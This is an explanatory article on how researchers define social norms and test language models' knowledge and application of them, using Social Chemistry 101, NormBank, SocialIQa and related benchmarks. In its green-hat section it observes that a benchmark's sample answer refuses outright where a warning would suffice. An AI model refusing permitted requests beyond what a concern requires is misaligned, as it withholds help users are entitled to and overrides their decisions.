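# Measuring Whether Language Models Know Social Norms and Whether They Act on Them

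## What it means to know a social norm and to act on it

A social norm is a shared expectation in a community about how to behave in a given situation. Norms govern greetings and gifts, how close to stand to a stranger, and what to say at a funeral. People rarely write them down, and those who move abroad learn them slowly, often by getting them wrong. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn norms from text instead. People now use these models to draft letters, plan visits and run errands online, and in each task a model can follow or break a norm that nobody has mentioned. Researchers therefore test both whether a model can say what a norm requires and whether its output follows the norm when the conversation is about something else.

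### Bicchieri's account of social norms

Several of these researchers take their definition from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who set it out in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. Put simply, people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others expect them to follow it too. The formal version takes a behavioural rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

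- Each of these people knows that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
- Each of them prefers to conform to R in such situations, provided that they believe enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to conform (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that the others may reward or punish them.

The preference in the second condition is conditional, which Bicchieri illustrates with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In her version, both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. Someone who cares only about the money defects whatever the other player does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks joint cooperation first, joint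 defection second, defecting against a cooperator third and cooperating alone last, so they do whatever they expect the other player to do.

The definition implies that a norm can exist while nobody is following it. *The Rules We Live By* cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. Nobody was returning a favour on those nights, but only a norm of reciprocity explains why they worked in the dark. A norm also belongs to a particular population, so a rule can be a norm in one community but not in another. It covers a class of situations, with exceptions that members of the community understand. For example, a duty to return favours may lapse if the favour was a bribe. A norm is defeasible if it holds by default but further facts can override it.

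The expectations in this account are people's expectations. The definition is useful for testing a language model whether or not the model fears gossip or wants to conform, because the norm is a fact about a community and the test measures whether the model's output fits that fact.

Bicchieri defines social norms more narrowly than most tests of language models do. She counts rules of etiquette as conventions, because people follow them mainly to coordinate with each other and lose little by doing so. She reserves "social norm" for rules that often go against narrow self-interest, such as sharing fairly. The tests tend to group table manners, fairness and taboos together, and all of these fit the looser definition of a social norm as a shared expectation about how to behave.

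### Descriptive norms, injunctive norms, laws and personal values

A descriptive norm concerns what people do, and an injunctive norm concerns what people approve of. In an office where everyone reads email during meetings and everyone thinks it rude, the descriptive norm is to read email and the injunctive norm is not to. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, a study of how people and models expect others to react to broken norms, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction by asking separately what an onlooker would do and what an onlooker should do. They link the first question to Bicchieri's empirical expectations and the second to her normative expectations. (Bicchieri herself uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for things like fashions and fads, which people follow because others do.) If a test item asks only whether something is "normal", a model could reasonably answer about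 either kind of norm.

People can also be wrong about what their neighbours approve of. *The Rules We Live By* reports a survey from the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. In some communities most people privately dislike a norm but keep obeying it, each assuming that the others believe in it. A test built from human judgements therefore measures different things depending on whether it asks people if they personally object to something or if their community does.

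Unlike social norms, laws are explicit and carry formal penalties. The penalties for breaking a social norm are informal, ranging from a raised eyebrow to ostracism. Personal values differ from both because a person can hold them regardless of what anyone else does or thinks. Bicchieri separates all three with the example of a country where the law forbids bribing officials and many citizens sincerely condemn bribery, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. An observer who knew the law and a citizen's values still could not tell whether that citizen would pay a bribe. In a later chapter, *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), she predicts that when personal beliefs conflict with perceived social expectations, the expectations will usually guide behaviour.

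She separates moral norms from social ones by the excuses people accept. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "the other soldiers did it too" does not excuse an atrocity. She allows that the line may not be sharp.

Norms and laws are also hard to separate in practice. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a Spanish ban on smoking in public places as an example of a taboo, but the ban reads more like a law. A model that refuses to help someone get round it may be responding to the legal rule, so such an item is weak evidence of how the model responds to social norms.

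### How language models are trained and tested

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text by adjusting its internal numbers. The text includes etiquette guides, travel advice and many scenes in which people keep or break norms without comment. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) raise the concern in *Where Norms and References Collide* that, because text often leaves norms implicit, exposure to a great deal of it may not be enough to learn them. In the second stage, developers tune the model to answer requests. They usually combine supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make the preferred kind more likely. Raters generally favour answers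 that do what the user asked, which can conflict with a norm the user has overlooked. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, where they can bring up a norm before they answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, so every model gets the same test. For social norms, an item might be a yes-or-no question with an answer key, or an open request whose reply somebody has to read and judge. Answer keys make scoring easy, but they restrict the test to questions with short answers, and most requests to an assistant need longer replies.

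### Knowing a norm and applying it

Norm knowledge is the ability to state a norm, or to judge behaviour by it, when asked directly. Norm application is following a norm in a situation where nobody has mentioned it. A model can know a norm without applying it. The knowledge-behaviour gap is the share of norms that a model answers questions about correctly but breaks when it has to act.

Abrams and colleagues make a similar distinction between classifying an action as a violation after it happens and applying a norm to understand a request. In their example, someone in a shared kitchen asks an assistant for a mug. Three mugs are within reach, one clean and two with old coffee in them. The speaker almost certainly means the clean one, because people serve drinks in clean cups. If the two of them were clearing up after an event, the same words would more likely refer to the dirty mugs. An assistant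 that could recite the norm about clean cups might still hand over the wrong mug, since the request doesn't mention cleanliness.

People show gaps of this sort too. Bicchieri notes that even personal beliefs acquired in childhood, such as a belief in honesty, tend not to correlate with behaviour. Part of her explanation is that people often follow norms automatically. A person entering a situation compares it, without much thought, with others they remember, and the comparison determines which norm comes to mind. If the situation looks like one of a different kind, the relevant norm may never come to mind. Language models are only partly similar. People often break norms they know because they stand to gain, whereas a model gains nothing in that sense by drafting a tactless letter. But a model's reply also depends on its input, and a cue (anything in the prompt that points to the relevant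 norm) can change it.

### From knowledge to action: the green hat

Suppose a user wants a present for a Chinese man, suggests a green hat, and then writes, "Help me write a card to go with this green hat." In China, saying that a man wears a green hat means that his wife is unfaithful. He and colleagues, whose benchmark of cultural taboos, CulShield, is the source of this example, report that a green hat has favourable and even holy associations in Saudi Arabia. Getting from the user's request to a good reply involves five steps. They are a way of sorting failures, and a model need not carry them out separately or in this order.

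The model has to detect that a norm is relevant, even though the user asks for a few warm sentences and mentions the colour of the hat only in passing. If it doesn't, it writes a competent card, perhaps with a line about keeping warm in winter, but with no sign that the gift could be a problem.

The norm that applies here is the recipient's, whatever language the user writes in and wherever the user lives. A model that relies on the user's local norms instead may describe green as a cheerful colour in the card. Warning a user against giving the hat to a Saudi friend would be the opposite mistake, over-sensitivity, which means treating acceptable behaviour as a violation. Nationality is only a rough guide to which norm applies. CulShield marks some taboos as belonging to a region, religion or ethnic group within a country, and a man who grew up far from China may find the hat merely odd. If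 the user never said who the hat was for, it would be sensible for the model to ask.

The model must then recall what the norm says. It may never have learned the norm about green hats, or may have learned it inaccurately. CulShield lists clocks and umbrellas alongside green hats as gifts to avoid in China, and a model that recalls only that some gifts give offence there could warn against the wrong object. It might also apply the norm to everything green and advise against a green scarf.

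After recalling the norm, the model has to weigh it against the request. The user wants a card, and tuning has made the model inclined to provide one, so it may mention the unfaithful wife in its written reasoning and still produce the card. The norm also has exceptions, so the model can err by giving it too much weight. For example, the man may be an actor who needs a green hat for a part and has asked for this one. The hat would then not be an insult, and the norm would give the model no reason to refuse.

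Last, the model has to act on the result. It can reach the right conclusion and still reply poorly. For instance, it might write an affectionate card and mention that green hats have "certain connotations" in China only in a final line that the user may never read. CulShield's sample answer declines to help a user pick out such a hat for a Chinese friend, explains the meaning of the phrase and suggests another colour or present. Declining may be more than the norm requires. A plain warning at the top, with an offer to write the card if the user still wants it, would protect the recipient nearly as well and leave the decision with the user. A test's scoring rule determines whether that reply counts as a success.

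Now compare the card with a direct question about the same norm: "Can one give a green hat to a Chinese man?"

| Step | The direct question | The request for a card |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a norm is relevant | The question is about whether the gift is acceptable | The colour is a passing detail |
| Work out whose norm applies | The question names a Chinese man | The man appears only earlier in the conversation |
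| Recall the norm | The model must supply it | The model must supply it |
| Weigh it against the request | No other task competes with it | The user wants a card |
| Act | "No" is enough | The reply has to warn the user before the gift is given |

The direct question leaves the model little to do except recall the norm, so a correct "no" is evidence of little else. It is weak evidence even of recall, because a guess will be right half the time and the wording of the question hints that something is wrong with the hat. Producing a good card requires all five steps, so a bad card does not show which step failed. If the same model also gets the direct question wrong, it most likely does not know the norm, and the case does not count towards the knowledge-behaviour gap.

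One way to find the weak step is to add cues to the request gradually. If a general reminder to think about the recipient's culture is enough to produce a warning, the model could recall the norm but had probably failed to notice that it was relevant. If the reply improves only when the prompt states what a green hat means in China, the more likely fault is recall. If the model still writes the cheerful card after that, the fault lies in weighing or acting. The inference is not certain, because a reminder about culture also suggests that the user wants to avoid giving offence, which may change how much the norm counts against the request.

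## Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank: collections of written norms

Before anyone can test whether a model knows or applies norms, somebody has to put the norms into words, as He and colleagues did for taboos such as the green hat. Two earlier collections, each with more than 100,000 entries, cover everyday behaviour more generally. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains one-sentence rules that people thought of in response to ordinary situations. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists the circumstances that make a given behaviour normal or out of place. Later researchers have taken test questions, training data and prompts from these collections.

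### Situations and rules of thumb

Forbes and colleagues started from 104,000 situations, each a single sentence. About 30,000 are titles of posts on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Another 32,000 are titles from r/confessions, and 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. The remaining 30,000 are sentences from ROCStories, a set of short stories about everyday life, and are generally less controversial. Some situations are minor, such as "banning my ex from my Spotify account". The collection leaves out the body of each post and the r/AmItheAsshole votes on who was at fault, so the people who wrote the rules knew only what was in the title of each quarrel.

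The choice of sources probably affects which norms the collection covers. People post about trouble with partners, friends and relatives, so the collection should include many norms about these relationships. It may miss norms that hardly anyone breaks, because people have little reason to post about them.

Crowd workers read each situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb that it suggested. A rule of thumb joins an action to a judgement, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The 292,000 rules average ten words each, and about 260,000 are unique. The instructions told workers to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense without the situation, and rules for the same situation could not be rewordings or inversions of each other.

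Workers also had to write norms at the right level of generality. For the situation "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", the guidelines reject "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" because it only restates the event with a judgement, and "It's rude to be cheap" because it is too broad to be about tipping. They accept "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores", which applies to other days and other shops.

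### Four rules for one punch

A single situation can call up several norms. For "punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list four rules:

| Rule of thumb | Whom it concerns | What it implies about the situation |
|---|---|---|
| It is unacceptable to injure a person | The narrator | The punch was wrong |
| People should not steal from others | The friend | The theft was wrong |
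| It is bad to betray a friend | The friend | The theft was also a breach of friendship |
| It is OK to want to take revenge | The narrator | The wish to hit back is understandable |

The rule against injury conflicts only partly with the rule about revenge, because a person may be entitled to want revenge and still be wrong to take it. The two rules about the friend explain why the narrator was angry, but they don't excuse the punch. Workers marked the people in each situation and recorded which of them should follow each rule, to keep such perspectives separate.

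The collection does not rank the four rules, so a tester would have to get the answer to "Was the punch justified?" elsewhere. The same problem arises if a user asks an assistant to write to the friend the next day. Under the norm against injury, the user should apologize, and under the norm against theft, the user may ask for the money back. A tester who scored the message against only one of these rules could fail a good message.

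### The attributes of a rule

In a further step, workers isolated the action in each rule and labelled the rule and the action with 12 attributes. Some rules went to several workers, which brought the total to 365,000 sets of labels. Four of the attributes matter most for testing:

| Attribute | What the worker had to decide | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | How good or bad the action is according to the rule | Five steps from very bad to very good |
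| Expected agreement | What portion of people probably agree | Five bands from under 1% to over 90% |
| Cultural pressure | How much pressure the worker, or people they know, feel about the action | Five steps from strong pressure against to strong pressure for |
| Legality | How legal the action is where the worker lives | Legal, illegal, or tolerated depending on circumstances |

For moral judgement, workers had to record the verdict in the rule even if they disagreed with it. They could show their disagreement only by choosing a low figure for expected agreement. The collection can therefore include eccentric rules with firm verdicts, and anyone who used the verdicts alone as an answer key would treat some fringe opinions as norms.

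Expected agreement and cultural pressure are closer to the expectations in Bicchieri's account. Cultural pressure can differ from moral judgement. In the guidelines, wearing clothes is only "expected" on the moral scale, between bad and good, but the cultural pressure to do it is strong. Expected agreement is a worker's guess about other people's opinions, so it can be wrong, as the Oregon landlords' guesses about their peers were.

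Another attribute sorts the rules into morality, social norms, advice and statements about how things are. "It is nice to be tall" belongs to the last group, and a reminder to take prescribed medicine counts as advice. The collection therefore has fewer than 292,000 social norms, even on the loose definition most tests use. The categories overlap, so filtering by them would not give an exact count.

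### NormBank starts from the behaviour

A rule of thumb usually describes the ordinary case and leaves out the exceptions. Ziems and colleagues wanted the exceptions, so they gave each annotator a behaviour and a setting, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asked for conditions that would make the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is still checking in, but a patient in the chair may well have to spit. NormBank contains about 155,000 norms of this form, with an average of 2.6 conditions each.

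The conditions follow a taxonomy called SCENE, which borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Goffman described social life as a performance, in which people play roles before an audience and try to stay in character. The taxonomy has five parts:

- **Setting:** the place, such as a restaurant, a bus or a classroom. There are 129 settings.
- **Environment:** the surroundings, including noise, crowding, weather, time of day, holidays and the country.
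- **Roles:** the parts people play in the setting, such as customer and waiter. There are 928 of these.
- **Attributes:** characteristics of a person, including age, religion, diet and marital status, and passing states such as dizziness.
- **Behaviours:** the action in question and anything else the person is doing at the time.

Ziems and colleagues took the settings from two existing databases and drew most of the environmental conditions and attributes from research on how norms form. For roles and behaviours, they prompted GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with unfinished phrases such as "Some roles at a casino:". They asked for both ordinary and unexpected behaviours, then filtered the behaviours by program and by hand. Annotators could add conditions missing from the menus, but they judged behaviours that GPT-3 had proposed, so NormBank is unlikely to contain norms about behaviours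 that GPT-3 never produced for a given setting.

Annotators joined their conditions with "and" and "or", which are easy to get wrong. One question in the qualifying quiz concerned eating shrimp in a restaurant. The condition for when this is unexpected should say that the person is Jewish or Hindu or vegan or vegetarian. A candidate who used "and" instead would describe only somebody who was all four at once. The condition for when eating shrimp is okay does need "and", because it has to rule out all four. Candidates needed five right answers out of six to go on.

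### How a norm reverses

Drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but goes against the norm for a barista in the middle of a shift. Ziems and colleagues add that a child who drinks hot coffee in a classroom also violates a norm. The norm that allows coffee in cafés is therefore defeasible, meaning that details of the situation can override it.

Logicians call reasoning with such norms non-monotonic. In ordinary deduction, adding a premise never removes a conclusion that already followed. Suppose L(s, b, C) is the label that behaviour b receives in setting s under a set of conditions C. If norms worked like deduction, L(s, b, C) = okay would guarantee L(s, b, C ∪ {c}) = okay for any extra condition c consistent with C. But if s is a café, b is drinking coffee, and C contains only the fact that the person is an adult, the label is okay, and adding the condition that this adult is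 serving behind the counter changes it to unexpected. A third fact, such as a manager asking the barista to taste a new roast, might change it back.

A model also cannot find the label by checking each condition separately, because some behavior breaks a norm only when two conditions hold together. It is typically okay for a waiter to drink soda, and for someone to drink soda while working, but a waiter should not drink soda while serving customers. Examples like these are useful for testing because a model that had only learned to associate coffee with cafés and soda with restaurants would get the barista and the waiter wrong.

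NormBank's three labels mix descriptive and injunctive norms. "Unexpected" covers behaviour that people forbid or stigmatise, but also behaviour that is just very unlikely. One entry, for example, labels growing tomatoes in a garden as unexpected if the temperature is freezing and the gardener has no greenhouse. Neighbours would think this foolish, but it breaks no social norm. "Expected" similarly covers both duties and things that people are very likely to do. Ziems and colleagues chose these terms deliberately, because they wanted to record regularities in social life without ruling on what people ought to do. A tester who needs clear violations therefore has to pick them out by hand.

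### How reliable the entries are

NormBank's annotators had more training than crowd workers often get. After the quiz, they did a trial round in which Ziems and colleagues wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 submissions. Median pay was $30 an hour. The researchers then audited three random samples of 250 annotations.

Even so, when separate evaluators rated a sample of the finished entries, a majority judged only 55% of them fully correct, meaning that the conditions produced the stated label. The evaluators found that the conditions could all hold at once in 82.5% of entries. They rated about 82% of the individual conditions relevant and 73% normative, meaning that the condition helped to express a rule or expectation about behaviour.

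Some of the remaining 45% are correct. One annotator wrote that Cambodians normally honour their ancestors on Cambodian New Year, which is true, but another, who evidently did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in how annotators see the world, which they think probably stem from age, profession and outlook. This explanation is plausible, but one example does not show how many of the disputed entries are correct.

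Unusual situations may also have lowered the share of human entries judged correct. Evaluators rated 61% of the entries from a later version of GPT-3 as correct, a higher share than for the human entries. Ziems and colleagues suggest that the model kept to more typical cases, whose norms are easier to confirm, while the human annotators had to think of uncommon ones. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 knew norms better than people did.

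Whatever the cause, the raw entries are unreliable as an answer key. A model that always gave the majority's answer could be marked wrong on up to 45% of such items. Anyone building a test from NormBank should have several people check each item, preferably people who know the community concerned.

Social Chemistry has a similar weakness, because most of its rules were each labeled by only one worker. The exception is a set of 400 rules that were each labeled by 50 workers. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, measured how consistently these workers estimated the share of people who would agree with a rule. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.032. The workers were not necessarily guessing, because alpha can also be low when nearly all the rules draw the same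 few answers. But a tester would want the estimates to separate rules that everyone accepts from rules that people dispute, and they did not do so reliably.

### Who wrote the norms

Social Chemistry 101 covers only the English-speaking cultures of North America. Of the 137 workers who took part, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. NormBank's annotators were English speakers living in the United States in 2022.

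NormBank is less international than the 195 countries in its environment menu imply. An entry about behaviour in Cambodia or Saudi Arabia records what someone living in the United States thinks is normal there. That person may know the country well, as the entry about Cambodian New Year suggests, but the collection procedure did not require it. A score on either collection therefore mainly measures how well a model's answers match norms as residents of the United States see them.

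Americans also differ among themselves. On the 400 rules with many annotators, Forbes and colleagues found that women and people in more urban areas expected more of the public to agree with a rule. The effects were small, and the only characteristic related to ratings of cultural pressure was the political leaning of the annotator's state.

The norms also date from particular years. Workers wrote and labelled the rules in Social Chemistry between November 2019 and May 2020. Its guidelines include the rule that it is good to shake hands with an opponent after losing, but by May 2020 the coronavirus pandemic had led many people to stop shaking hands. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) object more generally that such work treats norms as stable features of an environment, when norms are whatever a group currently enforces.

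### Early results with trained models

Both teams trained language models on their collections, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. Forbes and colleagues trained several models to write a rule of thumb for a situation they had not seen. Human raters gave the rules from the best model, T5, an average relevance score of 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random. The models were less reliable when a rule had to match a whole set of attributes, such as high expected agreement about an action that is legal but frowned upon.

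Ziems and colleagues trained three small models to predict whether a behaviour was expected, okay or unexpected. They held back a tenth of NormBank for the final test and made sure no combination of setting and behaviour appeared in both training and test data. RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, predicted the right label 75.4% of the time. BERT reached 74.6% and ALBERT 71.0%.

A model could match 75% of the labels even though evaluators accepted only 55% of the entries, because the same pool of annotators wrote the training and test data. A model that picked up their habits would get credit for repeating their mistakes. The two figures also come from different samples. The scores show that a small model can learn the patterns in the labels from more than 100,000 examples, but they are a poor guide to how an assistant without that training would do.

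Some of what the models learned carried over to other tasks. In one, a model chooses the less ethical of two actions. Training RoBERTa on NormBank beforehand raised its accuracy on this task from 64.3% to 71.1%. This is still a gain in norm knowledge, because the model is judging actions it is given.

### From a written norm to a test

To test whether a model knows the rule about the blender, a tester can just ask it whether running a blender at 5am is rude. Testing whether the model applies the norm takes more work. The tester has to invent a situation, such as a user who shares a flat with thin walls, starts work at six and wants a morning routine that includes a fresh smoothie. The prompt must not mention noise, because that would hint at the norm. The user must also be able to get what they want without breaking the norm, perhaps by blending the fruit the evening before. Finally, the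 tester has to decide whether a plan passes if it has the user make the smoothie at 5am but ends with a remark about the flatmates.

The written rule doesn't settle any of this. It also lacks the facts that would show whether it applies, because the guidelines required every rule to stand on its own. For example, running a blender at 5am bothers nobody if the person is alone in a farmhouse. NormBank is more helpful here because each entry includes conditions. A tester can take two entries that differ in one fact and have opposite labels, then write a request based on each. For instance, if the entries are about a customer and a barista drinking coffee, a model that warns the customer as readily as the barista is over-sensitive.

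The norms in both collections are also hard to test on an assistant because they govern what people do, including physical acts such as drinking coffee or punching a friend. An assistant instead writes messages, gives advice and makes plans, so the tester has to find a task in which its output could keep or break the norm. This is straightforward for the norm against betraying a friend, which can apply to a draft message, but much harder for a norm about wearing clothes in public.

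*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows part of this conversion at scale, though for training rather than testing. The paper cites both collections as earlier work but takes its norms from other sources, which cover 124 countries and regions. A language model expanded norms into three types of scenario, in which a person has yet to act, follows the norm, or breaks it. The researchers then screened the scenarios for text that gave the norm away. The scenarios in which the person has yet to act are close to what a test of norm application needs, but they would still need a task for the model.

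A model trained on the scenarios wrote down the relevant norms, and a smaller model received those norms and answered the user. On a set of culturally sensitive queries, the share of the smaller model's replies with at least one claim that matched the reference norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. A model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's free text, identified the matches. Two human annotators found a similar rise, from 51% to 73%, on a sample of 50 queries. With norms from a version of the first model without this training, the smaller model already reached 72.7%, so putting a plausible norm in the prompt was apparently enough for most of the improvement. However, the measure counts a reply as a match if it mentions the norm, even if it also recommends something that breaks it.

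### Uses since 2025

Galarnyk and colleagues used Social Chemistry to test norm knowledge. For each of the 400 rules with 50 annotators, they asked 11 language models what portion of people probably agree with the rule, the same question the annotators had answered. They placed the five possible answers on a scale from 0 to 4 and measured the distance between the model's answer and the annotators' most common one. A distance of 0 is an exact match, and a distance of 1 means the model was one answer away.

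With the most helpful prompt, which explained the options in a table, Llama-3.1-405B was on average about half a band away from the workers' most common answer. Some models' scores depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Llama-3.1-8B was off by about 0.8 bands with a bare list of options and about 2.5 when the prompt described each option in ordinary text. The model's knowledge of norms is unlikely to have changed between the two prompts, so at least one of these scores reflects how it handled the format more than what it knew. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date as a ranking. The most common answer is also an uncertain target because the workers agreed so little.

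The study also compared each model with groups of workers divided by age, income and other characteristics, and most models were closest to workers under 30. The 11 models only had to choose a band, not act on a rule.

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) retrieved five NormBank entries at a time as cues for a model planning household and public errands. They point out that collections like NormBank can establish whether a model can represent or retrieve a norm, but not whether it will act on one that nobody has stated.

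## SocialIQa and the prediction of human judgements: what models know when asked

Asking a model a direct question is much simpler than finding a task in which it might break a norm. The tester can also ask people the same question and compare the answers. Some tests use multiple-choice questions about why people act as they do. Others ask the model to predict how people would rate a behaviour or react to somebody who broke a norm.

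### How SocialIQa works

*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large benchmark of reasoning about everyday social situations. The benchmark, which most later papers spell SocialIQa, has about 38,000 questions, each with a short context and three possible answers. In one item, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared all over the floor. The question is what Alex will want to do next, and the options are to taste the food, to mop up (the correct answer), or to run around in the mess.

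The situations come from ATOMIC, a collection of 24,000 short events with notes on their likely causes and effects. Crowd workers turned each event into a sentence about a named person, added some detail, and wrote both correct and wrong answers to a question about it. But people tend to write deliberately wrong answers in a slightly different style, which a model can learn to spot.

Sap and colleagues therefore collected a second kind of wrong answer by giving workers the same context with a different question and asking for correct answers to that question. For the spilled food, the other question was what Alex needed to do beforehand, and one answer was "get ready to eat". That is wrong as an answer to what Alex will want to do next, but it fits the topic and reads like a sincere answer. The options still contained some clues to the right answer. BERT-large, an early language model that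 the researchers trained on SocialIQa, picked the right answer 45.5% of the time when it saw only the three options, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

SocialIQa tests inference about people more than it tests norms. Most of its questions are about what somebody will want, feel or need, so the right answer is the most likely one, whether or not anyone would approve of it. In one item, Tracy accidentally presses against Austin in a small elevator and it is awkward. The correct answer to why Tracy did this is that she was squeezing into the elevator. A norm about personal space explains the awkwardness, but a model can answer correctly without knowing that norm.

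Some items come closer to testing knowledge of a norm. In one, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children for the summer, and the correct answer is that Tracy will want to let Aubrey know that they are appreciated. People generally expect thanks for this sort of help, so knowing the norm would help a model choose that answer. But the answer would be the same if people commonly felt grateful and nobody expected them to.

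### Scores from 2019 to 2024

People chose the official answer to 87% of a sample of SocialIQa's public development questions and 84% of a sample from the hidden test set. BERT-large reached 64.5% on the test set. Three years later, *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) reported that GPT-3 reached only 55% on the development questions, even with worked examples in the prompt. The paper cited 73% for PaLM, a larger model from Google, and 83% for a model that other researchers had trained on SocialIQa questions. GPT-3 often confused the people in a story. In the babysitting item, for example, it answered that Tracy would want to save up for a vacation, which is more likely Aubrey's plan for the money.

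GPT-3's low score may be partly due to the scoring method. The researchers computed how likely GPT-3 rated each answer as a continuation of the context and question, and took the most likely one. A model tested this way is never shown the options together, as people are. In *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) found that Llama 3 70B scored 51% on SocialIQa when each answer was scored separately and 73% when the prompt listed all three. With the options listed, the best models in his comparison scored about 5% below people.

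### Errors in the answer key

SocialIQa's answer key has since turned out to be unreliable. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, had two researchers review all 1,954 development questions, and they judged 576 of them (29.5%) to be flawed. The largest group, 361 questions, had problems of meaning, such as wording so vague that several answers fit equally well. Another 130 had implausible or socially odd answers, and 85 had mechanical faults such as duplicated options or broken grammar. Every model did better on the remaining questions:

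| Model | Accuracy on all 1,954 questions | Accuracy on the 1,378 sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% |
| o1-preview | 80% | 92% |

The audit may have caused some of the rise. Mousavi and colleagues used the models' mistakes to help find faulty questions, so the reviewers may have been more likely to judge a question faulty if models got it wrong. The figures also don't show that o1-preview does better than people, because the human score of 87% comes from a sample that included flawed questions.

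In a smaller but fairer comparison, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, had people rate the plausibility of each answer to 125 SocialIQa questions on its own, from 1 to 5. In 22.4% of the questions, the answer with the highest average rating was not the official one. In one question, Ash "redeemed themselves" by retaking a failed test, and the reader must choose how Ash will feel. Raters gave "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the official answer. When people saw all three options together, their majority choice matched the official answer in over 87% of questions, so some of the mismatches probably come from rating the answers one at a time.

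On questions where the ratings agreed with the answer key, people chose the official answer 94.4% of the time and GPT-4 89.9%. On the disputed questions, people chose it 71.2% of the time and GPT-4 53.8%. Much of GPT-4's apparent shortfall therefore came from questions whose official answer is doubtful.

No SocialIQa scores appear to have been published for the frontier models of 2026. Such scores would be hard to interpret anyway, because models from 2024 already scored about as high as the answer key lets a tester measure.

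It is also unclear how well a SocialIQa score predicts performance on other social tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open models on SocialIQa, three other common-sense tests, and eight further tasks that require unstated knowledge about people or events. A cleaned version of SocialIQa ranked the models in much the same order as the original. Together, scores on the common-sense tests helped predict how well a model reasoned about mistaken beliefs and about whether a story was physically possible, but they poorly predicted how it handled sarcasm. The researchers found little evidence that a test like SocialIQa measures a separate social ability. Their models were fairly old, some of the tasks had fewer than 100 items, and none tested social norms.

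Newer tests of social reasoning are harder. *ZenGen* (2026) introduces SoMBench, which has 3,481 questions about mental states, interaction and judgements that depend on norms. The best of 20 models answered 72.08% correctly. The benchmark's builders rewrote many of the questions to make them harder and then used models to filter the results, so the score is a poor guide to how models handle ordinary social questions.

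### Predicting how Americans rate 555 behaviours

A more direct test of norm knowledge is to ask a model how appropriate a behaviour is and compare its answer with people's. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) does this for 555 scenarios, formed by pairing each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations. The behaviours include arguing, belching, flirting, reading and working on a laptop, and the situations include a bus, a church, a job interview and one's own room.

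The human ratings came from 555 people in the United States, recruited online in January 2023. Each person rated 50 scenarios on a scale from 0, extremely inappropriate, to 9, extremely appropriate. The researchers used each scenario's average rating as the measure of the norm.

The models had a different task. In the prompt, the researchers described the scale, told the model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated a scenario, and asked it to estimate their average rating to two decimal places. They put each scenario to each model five times and averaged the estimates.

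They then compared each model with each participant by mean absolute error, the average distance from the group's mean rating. If participant i gave scenario s the rating r(i, s), and the group's mean rating for that scenario was m(s), the participant's error is the average of |r(i, s) − m(s)| over the 50 scenarios they rated. A model's error is the same average with its estimates in place of the participant's ratings.

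GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since retired, had an error of 0.68, lower than that of every participant. Participants could give only whole numbers, which adds to their error, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the models' estimates rounded:

| Model | Error | Error after rounding | Share of participants with a larger error | The same share after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
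| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

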